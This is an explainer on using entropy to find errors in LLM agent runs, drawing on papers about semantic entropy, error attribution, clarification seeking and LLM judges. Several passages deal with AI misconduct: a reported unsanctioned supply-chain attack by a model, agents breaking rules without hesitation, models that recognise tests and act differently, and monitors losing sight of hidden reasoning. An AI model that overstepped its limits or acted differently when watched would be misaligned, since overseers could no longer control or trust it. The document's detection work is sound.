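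A model can also give a wrong answer with high probability and low semantic entropy when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collects such cases. Even with the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers, a significant share of the wrong ones are classed as confident. Because the model has the knowledge, a different prompt may produce the right answer. If the model never learned the fact, rewording is unlikely to help, and the tester needs an outside source.

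More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* describes HASSUM, in which a central agent gives subtasks to worker agents and checks their answers by sampling each one four more times. The central agent accepts an answer if semantic entropy is at most 1.1 and semantic density is at least 0.8. Density is high when the samples have similar embeddings, so vague answers can lower it even if they don't contradict each other. If an answer fails either test, the central agent usually asks again or consults another worker.

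These checks raised accuracy from 19% to 41% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, accuracy fell from 68% to 54% (HotpotQA) and from 55% to 45% (MuSiQue). Cognizant's *Building More Reliable Multi-Agent Systems with Semantic Uncertainty* (2026), a company account of the same research, explains that the extra reasoning often returned to the same wrong evidence. The checks helped on TruthfulQA because many of the original failures were vague or hedged answers, which density can detect, rather than confidently stated misconceptions.

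On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the two measures together raised accuracy from 70% to 78%, but entropy alone lowered it to 64%. Many of the original failures came from a single false premise that every sample repeated. The threshold of 1.1 may also have been too high. Two groups, "yes" and "no", have an entropy of at most 0.69 nats (1 bit), so the samples could exceed the threshold only if they were also grouped by their explanations.

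### A mistake carried forward

The entropy of a step depends on everything already in the agent's context. Suppose Mei's agent opens another customer's order at step 3 and uses that order number in all its later calls. Copying the number has almost no entropy because it is already in the context. The later steps follow sensibly from the mistake, so only step 3 could have had high entropy.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent misidentifies three regions, X, Y and Z, in its first step. The mistake passes into the inputs of a Python tool and then into the final answer. The paper defines the responsible step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would make the final answer correct.

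Some agents lose the evidence that could expose such a mistake. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniAgent, which answers questions about videos by requesting frames, audio or short clips. To save memory, the program deletes the footage after each turn and keeps only the agent's written notes. If a note is wrong, the agent can find out only by requesting more footage.

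An agent's confidence can even grow after a mistake. Oh and colleagues tracked average uncertainty during τ²-bench runs and found that, in the telecom domain, it fell more sharply toward the end of failed runs than of successful ones. Piatrashyn and colleagues saw the opposite in ALFWorld, where a small model's uncertainty rose as a failing run went on. A late fall in entropy is therefore poor evidence that an agent has recovered from a mistake.

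The best response is to trace the wrong value backward through the log. A program can find where the wrong order number first appears, and the tester can correct that step and restart the run from there. Other signs in the log, such as repeated actions and tool errors, can also help, since RUPA distinguished failed from successful runs even when their entropy was similar.

### A wrong result from a tool

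Suppose the shop's database lists a pet bed as available, but the record is a day old and the bed has sold out. The agent has no reason to doubt this tool result, and offering Mei the exchange is the right response to it, so the agent's entropy is as low as if the record were correct.

A tester could try to measure the result's surprisal, which is higher when the agent's model gives the returned text a lower probability. Oh and colleagues tested this idea on the simulated customer's messages by comparing each message's surprisal under the agent's model with its surprisal under the model that wrote it. The two distributions differed widely. Tool results may differ even more from what the agent's model would predict. Oh and colleagues see some promise in using a separate model to predict what the user or tool will return, but a stale record that looks like any other wouldn't get a low probability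 from that model either.

Oh and colleagues do not model unreliable or adversarial results in detail, and suggest that agents may need an explicit estimate of how much to trust each source. The test environment contains the true records, so a tester can more simply use a program to compare every tool result with them and mark the first mismatch, whatever the agent's entropy was.

### A deliberate breach of instructions

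An agent can also do something its instructions forbid without being uncertain. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on). AISI's summary gives no entropy values, so what follows is an argument about such cases.

Entropy doesn't show whether the chosen option is allowed. If Mei's agent is nearly certain to send the refund without her approval, its entropy is close to zero. A conflict between the agent's goal and its instructions could instead divide the probability between options, which would raise entropy.

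How often the agent breaks the rule sets a lower limit on its uncertainty. If it breaks the rule in 30% of runs from the same saved state, and all the randomness comes from the agent, the entropy over everything it might do from that point must be at least 0.61 nats. But that uncertainty may occur in the reasoning and be gone by the time the agent writes the action. If the agent breaks the rule in 1% of runs, the minimum is only 0.06 nats, and if it breaks the rule every time, the minimum is zero.

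The best way to catch errors that entropy misses is to check the agent's actions directly. A program can flag every refund the agent issues without first getting an explicit yes from the customer. A person or a second model has to check rules that require judgment.

### Several good next steps

High entropy can also mean that the agent had several correct steps to choose from. Oh and colleagues call this "intrinsic solution multiplicity" and list it as an open problem. Such multiplicity is common in agent tasks because nobody can specify every detail of a complex task in advance.

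Suppose the shop accepts either an email address or a name and postcode as identification. If Mei's agent is equally likely to ask for either, its candidate entropy is 0.69 nats, although both steps are fine. Merging paraphrases doesn't remove this flag, because the two steps are different in meaning.

A tester can check whether the choice affects success by restarting the run from that node, forcing each option in turn and letting the agent finish several times. If one option leads to success in 95% of runs and the other in 40%, an even split lowers the success rate by 27.5 percentage points compared with always taking the better option. A 90% to 10% split in favor of the better option lowers it by 5.5 points. If both options succeed 95% of the time, the split doesn't change the success rate, however high the entropy. Twenty restarts per option should be enough to reveal a 55-point gap,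 but not one of five or ten points.

### Forks where the agent rightly explores

At some high-entropy steps, the agent is investigating well. Xing and colleagues tested this with OmniAgent's successful runs on VideoMME, a set of questions about videos. They gave Gemini-2.5-Pro the question, the full run and its outcome, and asked it to pick the step that most determined the agent's path. The mean token entropy of this "fork step" was higher than the average over the run's steps in 79.2% of cases.

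In one run, the question was which company appears in the video but not in the audio.

| What the agent did | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|
| Scanned the video | 0.397 |
| Ruled out three companies from the audio and decided to look for the fourth on screen | 0.927 |
| Checked the remaining company | 0.790 |

A threshold of 0.85 would flag only the middle step, where the agent did what it should by looking for evidence before it answered.

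If fork steps were no different from others, roughly half of them would have above-average entropy, so 79.2% is evidence of a real difference. But a step can be above average without standing out. If the run contained only the three steps in the table, the average would be 0.70, and the final check would also exceed it. The model that picked the forks knew how each run ended, and Xing and colleagues don't report comparing its choices with human ones. They also left out failed runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether wrong choices at forks have even higher entropy. If they do, a higher threshold could still separate some of them from sound exploration.

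A flagged step that searches for more evidence is less urgent to review than one that changes a record or sends money. Sorting flagged steps by whether the tester could undo them would move many harmless choices between alternatives down the list. This is especially useful in web research, where agents often switch from one line of search to another.

### An unclear request

Oh and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from the user, from the tools and from the agent's own actions. The entropy of the agent's next step can reflect all three. Suppose an agent is evenly split between a return and an exchange for one of these reasons:

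- the customer's message could mean either
- two database records disagree about what she ordered
- the agent doesn't know the shop's rule for such cases

The entropy is 0.69 nats in all three cases, but the agent should ask the customer in the first, query the database again in the second, and read the policy in the third. Only the third involves a gap in the agent's own knowledge, and the first is caused by a faulty instruction.

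Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to separate uncertainty about the request from other uncertainty. His method uses scores that the agent states instead of entropy, but a single stated score also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. An agent looking for a shirt may report low confidence because many products are similar or because the user gave no color or size. Matsnev therefore had agents give two scores, one for their confidence in the action and one for how much the request left open. If the second score was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent had to ask for clarification.

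He tested this with five models on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the tasks, such as "put a mug somewhere", lacked a detail. He measured F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of unclear requests that the agent asked about. On ALFWorld, the average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than with a single confidence score. On WebShop, it was 0.46, also higher than with a single score.

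These gains are less impressive than they seem, because an agent that asked for clarification on every task would have an F1 of 0.67. Half its questions would be necessary, and it would miss no unclear tasks. On WebShop, the agents were right about whether to ask in only 49% of tasks on average. The best evidence for the method comes from GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, where 94% of its requests for clarification were necessary, though it asked about only 48% of the unclear tasks.

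Asking for the second score may also lower the success rate. Over all models and benchmarks, agents that gave only a confidence score succeeded in 28.6% of tasks, while agents that gave both scores and kept them in their history succeeded in 27.0%. Matsnev suggests that the agents spent part of their reasoning on the request for scores instead of the task. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

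A tester can separate the sources of entropy by removing one at a time. For an unclear request, the tester writes out each possible reading in full and measures the entropy again at the same node. If there are two readings and the entropy falls from 0.69 nats to an average of 0.10, about 0.59 nats came from the request. The subtraction is exact only if the agent's original probabilities equal the average of its probabilities under the two readings. Replacing contradictory database records with consistent ones would similarly show how much entropy came from the tools.

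### Training that lowers entropy

A threshold can also stop working when the developer trains the model further. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, tracked the average token entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it trained on maths problems. The entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 training steps and soon approached zero.

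Their formula for the change in entropy explains why. To a first approximation, rewarding a token lowers the distribution's entropy if the token's surprisal is below that entropy, and raises it if the surprisal is above. Suppose an agent gives the return a probability of 0.7 and the exchange 0.3, so the entropy is 0.61 nats. The return has a surprisal of 0.36 nats and the exchange 1.20, so rewarding the return lowers entropy and rewarding the exchange raises it. The agent also chooses the return more often, so the return has more chances to earn a reward. In the experiment, the updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it.

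A threshold of 0.5 nats would flag this choice before training. If training moves the split to 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.20 nats and the flag disappears. That is an improvement if the agent has learned which option is right. But if the right choice depends on a detail that the agent still ignores, the error remains and the tester no longer gets a warning.

Entropy can still rank answers well when its values are lower overall. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that further training usually made answer entropy track correctness more closely. Recalibrating the threshold on the new version of the model restores the number of flags, but checking whether those flags still find errors requires new labels. If nearly every entropy value is close to zero, which steps get flagged depends on tiny differences.

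Entropy doesn't have to collapse in training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues propose a method, OPEFO, that rebalances the updates that lower entropy and those that raise it. If the updates in a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and raise it by 1, OPEFO scales the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so the two cancel. They report more stable entropy and better results on maths problems. Two versions of a model can therefore differ in entropy because of the training method alone, and users of a closed model may not know which method its developer used.

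### From open models to closed ones

Most results on token entropy come from open-weight models, because developers of closed models often withhold token probabilities. But several causes of failure apply to any model because they follow from the definition of entropy. For example, five answers with the same wrong meaning have zero semantic entropy, and two equally good options produce high entropy.

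The measured AUROCs transfer much less well. Even among the open models that Ma, Cao and colleagues tested, entropy predicted failure well for some and no better than guessing for others. In a rare result for a closed model, Oh and colleagues found that token entropy predicted failed runs for GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench with an AUROC of 0.58 in the retail domain and 0.61 in telecom. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model that doesn't reason before it answers, so it is a poor guide to the closed frontier models of late 2026.

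Those models may differ for at least two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have lowered their entropy, although this depends on the training method. Frontier models are also increasingly able to recognize tests and adjust their behavior, according to AISI, so entropy measured in a test may not match entropy in use.

### Checks that find other errors

Comparing tool results with an independent source can catch errors that the agent has no reason to suspect. In one run, OmniAgent had to identify which statement about a Japanese dyeing technique was false. It read a panel in the video as listing ten stages, so it accepted the statement that there were ten and suspected a different one. It then listened to the narration, which gave more than 20 stages, and corrected its answer. A tester can measure how often an agent makes this kind of check by planting a few stale records and counting how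 often it looks for a second source before acting.

A second model can look for mistakes in the log without using the agent's probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on 693 runs, which averaged 7.6 steps. Each model had to decide whether the run's answer was wrong and, if so, name the responsible step. With a standard prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, finding the responsible step in 41.1% of the runs with wrong answers, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The table shows how the five closed models did on each type of error.

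| Type of error | Random guessing | Average of five closed models | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 9.6% | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Retrieval | 8.8% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| Reasoning | 10.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% |
| Wrong information from the user | 7.4% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Tool use | 7.2% | 11.6% | 19.4% |

Tool-use errors include missing calls and wrong arguments. The paper's summary gives 11.6% as the best model's result, and Cognizant repeats this, but the detailed results show that it is an average. GPT-5 found 4.9% of these errors, fewer than random guessing would find. Comparing a tool call's arguments and database changes with the expected ones is probably more reliable than asking a model to find the errors.

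When GPT-5, as the judge, read the steps one at a time and stopped at the first error it found, its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens. All these figures may be lower than a tester would see on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models fully agreed. The task is also hard for people, whose initial labels for the responsible step agreed 77.9% of the time.

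If possible, the judge should see the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given the chain of thought detected misbehavior better than those given only actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls the advantage large but adds that most frontier reasoning models are not perfectly monitorable. A judge that reads the reasoning could catch a deliberate breach made without hesitation, as long as the agent writes its plan down and the tester can read it. AISI warns that this kind of monitoring would be severely weakened if models reasoned in hidden internal states.

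Repeated runs show which failures are consistent. If gpt-4o had the same 61% chance of success on every retail task in *τ-bench* and its attempts were independent, it would have solved only about 2% of the tasks in all eight attempts. It solved about 25%, so it must solve some tasks much more reliably than others. Newer agents may have the same problem. Cognizant cites a Princeton University study of 15 agents in which accuracy improved over two years but reliability barely improved.

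If an agent succeeds at a task on some runs and fails on others, the tester can compare a good run with a bad one and look for high entropy around the point where they diverge. If it fails the same way every time, it may be relying on a false assumption or a wrong tool result, with low entropy at every step. It then makes sense to check the facts and tool results first, including those at unflagged steps.
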